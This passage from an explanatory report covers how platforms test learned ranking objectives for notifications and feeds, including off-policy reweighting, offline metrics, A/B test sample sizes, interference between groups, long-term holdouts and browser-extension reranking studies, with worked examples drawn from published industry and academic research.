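The benefit of the simulated tests depended on the correlation between simulated and live results. For an outcome with a squared correlation of 0.8, two live tests and 90 simulated ones gave better predictions than 18 live tests. For an outcome with a squared correlation of 0.09, the simulator didn't help until there were at least five live tests. A lot of the improvement came from using the simulator to learn which settings an outcome was sensitive to. It could identify those settings even when it got the size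 of the effect wrong.

In one case, Facebook used the method to tune 13 settings at once. Engineers had already tuned these by hand, and none of the first 20 live policies improved on their choices while keeping three other outcomes within their limits. After two more rounds, with 40 live policies and 160 simulated ones in total, Facebook had found significantly better settings.

This is good evidence that a biased simulator can save many live tests. It doesn't show that a platform can do without them, because the correction for the bias came from live results. Letham and Bakshy also predicted the left-out policies from others in the same batch, which is easier than forecasting a new kind of objective. Meta still relies on live tests. Chen and colleagues describe how Instagram tunes its weights by a similar kind of optimisation on live users and tests every new term in a randomised experiment.

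### Reweighting the log

The other way to forecast a launch uses what people really did. If the old system chose items partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice, analysts can give more weight to the records that the new policy would produce more often. This is the most common form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the results of a new policy from data collected under an old one. The weight of each record is the new probability divided by the old one:

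estimated outcome = (1/N) × Σ (new probability / old probability) × observed outcome

Suppose a platform shows notifications of type A 90% of the time and type B 10% of the time. Its log of 1,000 records has 900 of type A, with 90 opens, and 100 of type B, with 20 opens. The platform's team wants to know what would happen if it showed each type half the time.

Each type A record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each type B record gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 type A opens count as 50, and the 20 type B opens count as 100. The estimated open rate is 150 in 1,000 notifications, or 0.15, compared with 0.11 under the old policy.

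The estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 new records would be, because it relies heavily on a small number of old ones. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of records from the new policy that would be about as informative as the reweighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this case it is 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360. It falls quickly as the new policy moves away from the old one:

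| Share of type B under the new policy | Estimated open rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.11 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 900 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 360 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 123 |

Even 360 may be too high, because the formula ignores the outcomes. Just 20 real opens account for two thirds of the estimated opens. Jeunen and colleagues propose a stricter measure that divides the weighted total of the outcomes by the largest single contribution, which here gives 150/5, or 30. In their simulations, the usual 95% ranges missed the true answer too often when samples were small. Ranges based on the stricter measure became reliable with as little as a sixtieth of the data, on average.

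Chance can also affect how often each type appears. If type B appeared 120 times instead of 100, with the same open rates, the formula above would give 0.169. Self-normalised weighting reduces this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. The weights in this log add up to 1,089, so the estimate becomes 0.155, much closer to 0.15.

Both versions need common support, which means the old policy must have had some chance of showing anything the new one might show. Suppose the new policy is 50% type A, 30% type B and 20% a new type C that isn't in the log. The first formula gives an open rate of 0.11, which assumes nobody would open type C. Self-normalised weighting gives about 0.14, which assumes people would open type C as often as the average of the other two. The log contains no data to support either assumption. The average weight should be close to 1,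 so its value of 0.8 in this log is a warning sign.

Unlike a replay, reweighting doesn't need a model of how users behave, so it avoids that source of exaggeration. But it assumes that people would respond to each item as they did before. Users who open 20% of type B notifications when these are an occasional change from other types might open a smaller share if half their notifications were type B.

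### Comparing two policies with the same records

Reweighting can be better at choosing between two policies than at forecasting either of them. In the 50/50 example, the margin of error on the new policy's open rate is about 0.04. The estimated gain over the old policy is also 0.04, but its margin is about 0.032, so the new policy is probably better. The margin on the gain is smaller because both estimates use the same records. If people in the log happened to open type A more often than usual, both estimates are too high, and part of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors were independent, the margin on the gain would be about 0.045, and the true gain might be zero.

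Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) studied this effect in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, using data from Kuaishou, the Chinese video app. The dataset records how much of the video was watched for nearly every combination of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, so the researchers knew which policy was truly better. In one set of 10,000 simulated A/B tests of two fairly similar policies, the standard comparison of the two groups picked the worse policy 27% of the time, while reweighting the records of just one group picked it 9% of the time.

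This advantage disappeared when the policies differed a lot, because some of the weights became huge. Konishi and colleagues avoid this by comparing each policy with an imaginary one halfway between them. Their method works well. However, it needs live data from both policies, so it can make an A/B test more efficient but can't replace one.

The simulation also made reweighting easier than it would be on a live platform. Each user's interest in a video stayed the same however often the policy showed similar ones, and the researchers knew the exact probability of every choice. Real users get bored of similar videos, and a live platform's recorded probabilities may be wrong or missing.

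### ShareChat's randomised weights

Jeunen and colleagues tried reweighting on a much larger scale at ShareChat, a social media company, using two short-video platforms with more than 160 million monthly users each. They wanted to find better weights for the videos' scores, which were weighted sums of nine predictions, including likes, shares and the chance that the user would end the session.

The researchers treated the whole set of ranking weights as the choice, rather than reweighting individual videos. They randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks and recorded what those users did. This makes it possible to study outcomes for each user rather than each video, such as whether the user returns to the app.

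The weights could take any value, so hardly any user would have exactly the set the team wanted to evaluate. The team therefore counted users with similar weights, giving more importance to the closest ones. A narrow definition of "similar" leaves few users to count and makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one moves the estimate towards the average of everyone in the log.

When a platform randomises its weights across users, Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing them from a bell-shaped distribution around the current weights, rather than following the common practice of drawing each one evenly from a fixed range. With eight weights, even draws would give only about 17% of users all eight within the middle 80% of their ranges, leaving little data near the current settings, where most realistic improvements are. The sharp edges of the ranges also cause trouble for self-normalised weighting,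 because a search for the best policy can raise its estimate by moving towards or beyond an edge, where there is almost no data to check the estimate against.

The forecast for retention was too noisy to use, even with 4.5 million users. It pointed towards an improvement, but the range extended to a 300% increase, which no change to a ranking could produce. The team also forecast a learned reward, a combination of measurements trained on past A/B tests to detect changes associated with the platform's long-term goals. This forecast showed a statistically significant improvement.

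They then ran a two-week A/B test of the new weights with 6.4 million users. A second test, on the other platform, used different weights for different feeds. These are the 95% ranges for the live effects, adjusted for the number of outcomes:

| Outcome | First platform, 6.4 million users | Second platform, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (using the app the next day) | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
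| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learned reward rose in both tests, so the forecast had the right direction on the first platform. This is a success because the team had never deployed these weights before. The tests provide less evidence about how well the forecast predicted the size of the effect, because the forecast compared the new weights with the average of the randomised ones, while the live test compared them with the production weights. Engineers had already tuned the production weights, so they were probably harder to beat.

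The learned reward was meant to stand in for long-term goals like retention, but on the first platform the test detected no change in retention. The team could forecast the learned reward because it was less noisy, but it didn't fully capture the goals they cared about.

### What Twitter's three days could support

Twitter's notification data were much less suitable for this kind of forecast. Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of ordinary interactions, and they don't mention varying the ranking or recording the probability of each choice. If a system always sends the notification with the highest score, that notification has a probability of 1 and all other candidates have 0. Reweighting then can't estimate what would have happened if the platform had sent a different one. Three days is also too short to see whether people come back the following week.

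The notifications that Twitter sent at random would be more useful. Milli and colleagues used them to estimate one input to their model, but a random choice from a known list also gives common support. However, few of these notifications would match a new policy's choices. Suppose Twitter had sent a million of them, each picked from 1,000 candidates for that user. A policy that always sends its top candidate would have made the same choice about 1,000 times. If users opened 4% of those, the platform would have 40 opens to learn from. If one notification in 2,000 led to an opt-out, it would expect 0.5 opt-outs, so it would learn almost nothing about the harm it most needs to avoid.

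Randomising the weights slightly for a few weeks, as ShareChat did, would give much more relevant data. Most users would see nearly the same notifications as before, and the platform could link each set of weights to opt-outs and return visits.

### Forecasts can't correct the objective

Replays and reweighting both need someone to define the outcome first. If the outcome is estimated value, a replay adds up predicted estimates and reweighting averages recorded ones, so neither tests whether the estimates are right.

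In the invented survey from the previous section, the corrected model predicted that users would not value 15% of the notifications they replied to, but users said they did not value 40%. Suppose a new policy produces 10,000 more notifications with replies. Even if the platform forecast that increase perfectly, it would use the model to count 8,500 of them as valued, while users would say they valued 6,000. Collecting more logs would only make the platform more confident in the 8,500. A live launch would also seem to confirm that figure, because the platform would calculate the live value with the same model.

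A platform could solve this by surveying some of the users in a randomised log and reweighting their yes and no answers instead of the model's estimates. With the 50/50 policy from the earlier example, 10,000 answers would be as informative as about 3,600 answers collected under the new policy. That would usually be enough to find out whether users think the new ranking is better, and the result wouldn't depend on the "See less often" button.

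### Which offline measures have predicted live results

Before forecasting the effects of a launch, most teams look at simpler measures of how well a model predicts past behaviour. A common one is AUC, the probability that the model scores an item that received a certain response, such as a click, higher than one that didn't. Recent work at large companies suggests that these measures are useful for rejecting bad ideas but less reliable for choosing between good ones.

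*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how LinkedIn's engineers tried ranking the feed with a large language model that read each post and its details as text. The model looked promising in early offline tests but never beat the existing ranking live. It did well on posts from outside a member's network but struggled with posts from inside it, because the engineers found it hard to express the strength of a relationship in a text prompt. Separate offline results for the two kinds of post might have revealed this weakness earlier.

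A different model did succeed in live tests, increasing time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and shares by 3.52%. The gains were largest among the most active members, while new members showed no significant change. A forecast based on all the logs can miss a difference like this because active members produce most of the data.

The engineers also found that some of the gap between offline and live results had nothing to do with users. When they scored the same logged sessions with both the offline and the live systems, the scores disagreed, and this led them to numerous bugs in the live software. Any platform can run this check, and it should do so before blaming a disappointing launch on the objective. They also stopped removing some of the items without a response from their evaluation data, because this had inflated AUC and made it a worse guide to live results. (Removing them purely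 at random wouldn't change AUC on average, so the missing items were probably harder than most.)

Chen and colleagues had a similar experience at Instagram. They used an offline test to see how strongly each prediction reflected the viewer's existing habits. Where the link was strong, they considered adding a second term to the score for how far a post exceeded the viewer's usual level. They then ran live experiments on six terms of this general kind, comparing versions with the original prediction, the new term, both or neither. The version with both usually did best. In 26 direct comparisons with a version that had only one, it was significantly better in 17 and worse in one.

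But the results also suggested that the offline test should be used only to identify predictions worth adjusting, not to rank them, because a stronger offline result wasn't a reliable sign of a bigger live improvement. Six terms are too few to settle the question, especially as Instagram had already deployed all of them. If the offline test had rejected the weakest candidates earlier, its scores would be a poor guide to which of the remaining six was best.

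The most direct study of which offline metrics predict which online outcomes comes from e-commerce. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) built a single recommendation model for the German shopping site OTTO with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they tested a different balance on each of five random groups of users, covering about 26.5 million impressions.

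One of Wilm and Normann's offline measures was recall, the share of users' actual clicks that appeared in the model's top 20 suggestions. A 1% increase in recall went with about 0.9% more clicks per impression, but 0.2% fewer orders per click. Another measure, the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order, predicted orders per click, although much less precisely. Each measure therefore predicted the live outcome it most resembled. The extra clicks more than made up for the drop in orders per click, so the settings with higher recall sold more units overall. The trade-off partly reflects how Wilm and Normann built the model. Their significance tests treat millions of impressions as separate evidence when there were only five settings to compare, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

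An order on a shopping site is a fairly clear sign that the customer wanted the product. Social platforms lack such a clear signal, but they could still borrow the design. A platform could assign users at random to groups whose notifications are chosen with different balances between predicted clicks and predicted value, then ask users in each group whether their notifications were worth sending. If users in the groups with higher predicted value were no more likely to say yes, the platform would know that its offline score was a poor guide, even if it had predicted every click correctly.

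## Testing the objective on live users

An A/B test of a learned objective compares users on the new ranking (the treatment group) with users on the old one (the control group). The hard part is choosing which metrics to compare. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the workshop of 18 experts mentioned earlier, describes launch tests that typically run for one or two weeks and compare clicks, impressions and quality scores. But a team that ranks by estimated value because it distrusts clicks can't use clicks to decide whether the change worked.

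### What to compare

The most direct way to measure the outcome is to ask users. The platform can ask random samples of both groups the same question, such as "Was this worth sending you?", and compare the share of each sample that says yes.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2022 in which Facebook ranked posts partly by predicted negative feedback, such as pressing the X in a post's corner. The survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" was 3.3% higher than in the control group, and the measure of whether they helped people understand political issues was 3.9% higher. This is a good model for testing an objective based on "See less often", because Facebook used predicted complaints to rank posts and survey answers to evaluate the ranking.

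A survey can still mislead if it reaches only people who get notifications. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, of whom 700 like their notifications and 300 don't. Under the old ranking, 50 of the 300 turn notifications off, so 74% of the remaining 950 users like theirs. Under the new ranking, 150 turn them off, so 82% of the remaining 850 like theirs. The new ranking would score higher in the survey even though it tripled the opt-outs. The platform should also survey people who have opted out, and count opt-outs and complaints across everyone originally assigned to each group.

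The test should also track return visits. A fall would show that the new ranking is driving people away, though return visits don't measure value. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes outside surveys of regret as a further check. It treats regret or a reported loss of self-control among a meaningful number of users as a sign that a platform is failing to serve their long-term preferences.

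Before the test, the team should decide which outcome will determine its result. With five unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference even if the ranking has no effect. Outcomes can also conflict, and the team may be tempted to decide afterwards that the favourable one mattered most.

### Why the score and the button are poor judges

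Comparing the average estimated value in each group won't show whether the new notifications are better if the team fits the model separately to each group's logs. The Twitter model assumes that users value half of all notifications, so the average will come out at about one half in both groups, however good or bad the new notifications are.

The team could avoid this by fitting the model once and applying the same values to both groups. In the earlier invented example, a clicked notification had a value of 0.80 and an unclicked one about 0.47. If the new ranking raises the click rate from 10% to 15%, the average value rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. It would rise by the same amount even if the extra clicks came from teasing headlines that disappointed everyone who clicked.

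The score is still useful for finding faults. If its average doesn't rise in the treatment group, the system probably can't predict value well enough before sending a notification, and the team should fix that before asking users what they think.

A ranking can reduce the rate of "See less often" presses by sending notifications that users don't open, because users press the button more often after they have looked at a notification. Suppose users press it on 0.4% of clicked notifications and 0.05% of the rest. With a 10% click rate, a million notifications lead to 850 presses. If the click rate drops to 5%, they lead to 675, about a fifth fewer, even though nobody has received anything they value more. Presses also fall when annoyed users turn notifications off.

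*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. The paper comes from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant pointed out that engagement on day 7 might predict engagement on day 60 in past experiments, so a team might try to raise day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise, but it would probably no longer predict day-60 engagement as it had before. The same could happen to the button once a platform ranks by a score built on it.

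### How many users a test needs

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of observations each group needs:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual rate of the outcome and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The 16 gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% threshold. The rates in this table are invented but plausible:

| Outcome | Usual rate | Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
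|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing "See less often" | 0.1% of notifications | 5% of the rate | 6.4 million notifications |
| Turning notifications off within two weeks | 0.5% of users | 5% of the rate | 1.3 million users |
| Saying yes in a survey | 50% of answers | 1 percentage point | 40,000 answers |
| Using the app the next day | 50% of users | 0.1 percentage points | 4 million users |

Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the number of notifications it needs. Detecting a 2.5% change in presses would take about 26 million notifications in each group.

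The figure for presses also holds only if notifications are independent, and they may not be, because an irritated user may press the button on every notification they get. If each user receives m notifications and the correlation between two outcomes for the same user is r, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten notifications per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement from 6.4 million to about 12 million.

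Survey answers are far more efficient, although most people don't respond. If 5% do, the platform has to ask 800,000 people in each group to get 40,000 answers. Twitter can easily ask that many people, but a small platform can't.

In a user survey, the choice of question matters as much as the number of answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for a test to detect reliably. Such sentiment measures are, according to one Facebook document, "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." Effects on broad attitudes such as well-being or polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 160,000.

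In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to study a large change to its ranking. It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.02 standard deviations or more, so the change may still have had a smaller effect on a very large number of people.

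Narrower survey questions are better at detecting the effect of a change. An Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. A team testing notifications should therefore ask users about the notifications rather than about Twitter as a whole or their lives.

### Comparing people who opt out with people who stay

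Randomised tests are expensive, and critics object that platforms experiment on people without meaningful consent. A platform that lets users switch a feature off might instead compare users who switched it off with those who kept it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested this approach on four Twitter features for which they also had randomised results. One was algorithmic push notifications, the product the value model covers.

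Each of the four studies involved millions of users. The control group never received the feature. The treatment group received it by default but could opt out, and between 1% and 10% did. To imitate a study without an experiment, Milli and colleagues ignored the control group and compared treatment-group users who kept the feature with those who opted out.

Both methods had to estimate the same thing, the effect on people who kept the feature. In the randomised data this is

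effect on the treated = (treatment group average − control group average) / share of the treatment group that kept the feature

The formula divides by that share because people who opted out can't have contributed to the difference, assuming they behave as if they had never had the feature. This assumption might fail if, say, a week of irritating notifications put someone off Twitter for good, but Milli and colleagues don't expect that it failed in their studies.

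Comparing users who keep push notifications with users who turn them off can give the wrong answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 95% of users would keep notifications and 5% would turn them off. Without notifications, the first group spends 20 minutes a day on Twitter and the second spends 30. Notifications add one minute for those who keep them. The control group, which gets no notifications, then averages 20.5 minutes, and the treatment group averages 21.45. Dividing the difference of 0.95 minutes by the 95% share who keep notifications gives the correct effect of one extra minute. But within the treatment group, people who keep notifications spend 21 minutes and people who turn them off spend 30, so the simple comparison suggests that notifications reduce use by nine minutes a day.

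Analysts usually try to fix this by adjusting for other differences between the groups. Milli and colleagues had twelve facts about each account. They were its age, its numbers of tweets, followers and accounts followed, whether it was verified, whether Twitter had restricted it for breaking the rules, whether the user had marked its tweets as sensitive, whether it had a profile picture, and the user's settings for protected tweets, direct messages, location and personalised ads. They tried four estimates:

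- The difference in group means subtracts the leavers' average from the stayers' average, with no adjustment.
- Exact matching compares each stayer with leavers who have the same settings for protected tweets and direct messages and who also do or don't have a profile picture. Matching on more than these three facts would have left too little overlap between the groups.
- Regression adjustment uses all twelve facts to fit a linear formula for the leavers' outcomes, then applies it to the stayers to estimate what they would have done without the feature.
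- Propensity weighting estimates each user's chance e of staying and gives each leaver a weight of e/(1 − e). A leaver with a 98% chance of staying counts 49 times, and one with an 80% chance counts four times, so the reweighted leavers resemble the stayers.

None of the four estimates came close to the randomised result in any of the studies:

| Feature | Outcome | Randomised result | Estimates from opt-outs |
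|---|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Email notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Algorithmic timeline | Minutes on the timeline | Increase | Decrease |
| Filter for low-quality notifications | Blocks of strangers who mention the user | Decrease | Decrease, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

The randomised benchmark is a little weaker for the timeline. Because people switch between timeline types, Milli and colleagues kept only users who visited at least once and used one type throughout. Both criteria depend on what people did after assignment, so the remaining groups may no longer be perfectly comparable. The other three studies didn't restrict their samples this way, and two of them also gave the wrong sign.

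The usual diagnostic would not have revealed the problem. After weighting, analysts compare the averages of the known facts in the two groups and generally accept a gap below 0.1 standard deviations. Almost all the facts met that threshold, but the check can't detect differences in things that Twitter didn't measure, such as how much a person dislikes being interrupted.

Milli and colleagues offer two explanations for the wrong signs. The people who opt out may be the few who do use Twitter more without the feature, in which case the switch is working as intended. Or they may be "power users", who know where the settings are and spend a lot of time on Twitter anyway. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

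They call the deeper problem a "Catch-22". One reason to give users a choice is that nobody has an adequate model of what they want. But a comparison based on those choices is valid only if the analyst has accounted for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, which requires such a model. As they note, this isn't a formal contradiction, but more data won't solve it. Evidence from a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora supports their concern. Sigerson and colleagues report that a range of non-experimental methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects of advertising there, sometimes with the wrong sign.

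The Knight-Georgetown Institute regards users' own settings, where available, as the most robust evidence of long-term value, although only a fraction of users adopt them. The Twitter results don't contradict this, because an opt-out can be excellent evidence of what one person wants and still be a bad way to form a comparison group. Comparing opt-out rates between randomly assigned groups avoids the problem.

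### When one group affects the other

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if one person's version doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, and on a social platform it often does. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives this interference as a core reason randomised trials are limited there. Suppose the new ranking notifies someone of a friend's tweet, and they like it enough to reply. If the friend is in the control group and returns to read the reply, the control group gets part of the new ranking's benefit, so the test understates that benefit.

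Interference can also make a test show an effect that would disappear at full launch. Suppose a new ranking boosts half of all creators, while viewers spend the same total time as before. The boosted creators go from 50 to 60 of every 100 minutes, and the others go from 50 to 40. The boosted creators end the test 50% ahead, but boosting everyone would produce no overall gain because total viewing time doesn't change.

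The errors can be larger than the effect. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work at LinkedIn on competition for shared budgets, which found an interference bias of up to 230% of the effect. With a bias of that size, a true gain of 1% could appear as a gain of 3.3% or a loss of 1.3%.

The standard remedy is to split both viewers and creators, so that viewers in each group see only content from that group's creators. Shen and colleagues, who work at Snap, tested this split on a short-video platform. They used the same ranking in every group, so any loss of engagement came from the split itself. In a group with 10% of viewers, reducing the share of creators from 70% to 10% cut time spent viewing new content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3% and completed stories by 19.0%. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, that viewing time fell by 29.8%.

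They explain much of the loss by the smaller choice. The best match for a viewer among a thousand videos is usually better than the best among a hundred. If exceptionally good matches are rare but far better than the rest, the expected loss from keeping a share p of the catalogue is roughly

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that the best matches stand out more. The size of the platform doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger catalogue doesn't help. With less extreme matches the loss shrinks as the platform grows, though sometimes very slowly. The drop of 12.3% implies a 1/α of about 0.067, which would predict a loss of about 21% in the 2% group if the baseline was the same. The actual loss was larger, so thinning may not be the whole story in very small groups.

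Across the whole feed, the losses were about a tenth as large. These losses affect both groups in an isolated test, so they partly cancel in the comparison. But the test measures the new objective on a poorer catalogue than it would rank after launch. This matters most in tests of how well a ranking finds new creators, which is what platforms use this design for.

Viewer tests and creator tests measure different things, and LinkedIn runs both, according to *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023). *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a platform that receives over 4 million videos a day. The platform uses single tests to measure how much exposure new videos get. It measures the number of active creators in a long-term test of several changes together, because that number rises too gradually for one experiment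 to detect.

### When both versions learn from the same data

Two groups of users who never interact can still affect each other through the ranking models. Most platforms train these models on everyone's behaviour together. If the new ranking shows people more posts by little-known authors, the models learn which of those posts are good, and the old ranking starts recommending them too.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this on a recommender with millions of users. The platform assigned whole countries, not individuals, to a version that boosted recent content. In control countries, engagement with recent content was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. There was almost no such relationship among the treated countries, which suggests that knowledge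 flowed mainly from treated to control countries. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation across countries isn't fully rigorous evidence, and they don't estimate how much the flow distorted the measured effect.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) argues that pooled training pulls the control group towards the new policy, so the measured effects in its field experiment are lower bounds. That is reasonable for that experiment, but the effects measured in other tests may not be lower bounds. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that shared data could exaggerate how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten, because an algorithm can benefit from data generated by its competitor's exploration.

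A new value objective could benefit in this way. If 1% of users are on the new ranking, its models learn almost entirely from people on the old one. The test then measures how the objective performs with that data, but not with the data it would get if everyone were on the new ranking.

Training each version only on its own group's data stops the leak but creates another bias. With a 1% treatment group, the new models would have one ninety-ninth as much data as the old ones and would probably perform worse for that reason alone. A fairer design compares two small groups of equal size, each with models trained only on its own data, and leaves everyone else out of the comparison. Both sets of models will still be worse than the ones the platform would train after launch, because they have less data.

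### Effects that fade, grow or reverse

People often respond to a change because it is new. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Pinterest added badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A test that ended at the first figure would have overstated the lasting effect almost threefold. One platform at their workshop ignores the first few days of every test for this reason, though other participants doubted that novelty often changes the final decision.

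Other effects build slowly. Participants said that a ranking change can take around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, it reaches about 28% of its full size after two weeks and about 88% after three months. Detecting an effect at 28% of its full size takes 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect, so a short test can miss an important change.

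An effect can also change sign over time. Facebook sent some people only a few notifications, choosing the most relevant ones, and ran the experiment for a year. Use fell at first, then slowly recovered, and ended higher than in the control group. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the team's account, mentions notifications that the model expected users to rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. This is the closest published case to ranking notifications by estimated value, and Facebook would probably have rejected the change if the test had lasted only a week or two.

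The quoted account doesn't give the size of the gain. The experiment changed both the number of notifications and their relevance, so either could have caused the gain. A platform could separate the two effects with four groups, combining the old or new objective with the usual or a reduced number of notifications. If the new objective helps only when the number also falls, the platform may mostly need to send fewer notifications.

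Meta (2022) reports that Instagram also cut its notifications substantially without a decline in engagement, compared with a system based on the chance of a click. It chose the notifications and users for which sending would make the most difference. Someone who opens Instagram every morning anyway may click on a notification, but sending it has little effect on what they do.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two more reversals:

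| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the comparison group's |

Reversals like these are uncommon. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe weren't very worried about them and said that the public record exaggerates their frequency because surprising results get published. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same launch decision as the results after two months.

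That is reassuring for an ordinary product change, but much less so for a value objective. Participants thought reversals were more likely for three kinds of change, including changes to content quality or relevance signals. An objective that gives up some clicks to show people things they value is a change of that kind. Two months would also have been too short to see what happened at Facebook after one or two years.

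### Keeping some users on the old version

To measure slow effects, a platform can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months after launching the new one to everyone else. The holdout can be fairly small because the other group is so large. If the platform collects many more survey answers from everyone else, the 16 in the sample-size formula becomes 8 for the holdout, which then needs about 20,000 answers to detect a one-percentage-point difference near 50%.

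Twitter kept a holdout group on a chronological timeline from 2016. A 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that these users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the standard ranking. Their rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher. The holdout measured the combined effect of everything in the standard ranking, including terms such as quality scores, so this difference doesn't show that ranking by engagement reduces abuse.

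The package also changes while the holdout is running. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms often add new features to one side of a long test, and that a model changes as it retrains even when nobody edits it. After a year, a difference between the holdout and everyone else could reflect a dozen launches. To measure the effect of the value objective alone, a platform would need to give the holdout every update except that objective. This takes more work because engineers have to maintain two rankings.

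A holdout also gives some people what the platform believes is a worse product. Sigerson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Platforms that run even a few can check how well their two-week results predict long-term results. However, what they learn from notification tests may not apply to the main feed.

### Testing a ranking from outside

Researchers can sometimes run a live test without the platform's permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that intercepts a person's For You feed on X, sends it to a server for scoring and displays it in a new order. The extension added about three seconds when the feed first opened, in both the treatment and control groups.

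The researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the system flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed for seven days. A separate experiment added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own randomly assigned control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

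Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. They did so in a survey after the experiment and in short questions placed in the feed, and the feed questions also covered emotions. The table shows differences from the control group, with 95% ranges:

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
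| Warmth, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The effects on warmth are small, and two of the four ranges come close to zero, but opposite changes moved warmth in opposite directions, as expected if the ranking caused the effects. The survey afterwards found no significant effect on emotions, so the emotional effects were probably short-lived. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

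Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and think any effect would be small, but their figures give little reason to be confident that it would be. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These relative differences of 16% and 38% could be due to chance in a study of this size, but a platform would consider real drops half as large a serious problem.

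The same design could test whether people value a feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' reranking experiments on X, described earlier, asked participants to recognise a feed, not to say whether they preferred it. Researchers could instead rank one group's feed by predicted value and ask both groups, at matching positions, whether a post was worth seeing. In the experiment with fewer hostile posts, participants answered an average of 12.6 questions each about warmth in the feed, which gave about 4,600 answers in each half of the sample. With that many yes-or-no answers, researchers could detect a difference of about three percentage points if about half the answers were yes. The smallest detectable difference would be larger once the analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same people.

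Outsiders can reorder only the posts that X has already selected, or add posts from other participants' feeds. Piccardi and colleagues also had to ask people to use X through a desktop browser. A browser extension can't change which notifications X sends to a phone, so testing Twitter's original use of estimated value would still need the company's cooperation.

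## What changes after launch

A live test compares two rankings while most of the platform stays as it was. After a full launch, the rest starts to change too. Users receive different notifications, so they click, reply and complain at different rates. Creators notice which posts now reach people and make more like them. Both changes show up in the logs, and when the platform refits its value model to those logs, the ranking changes again.

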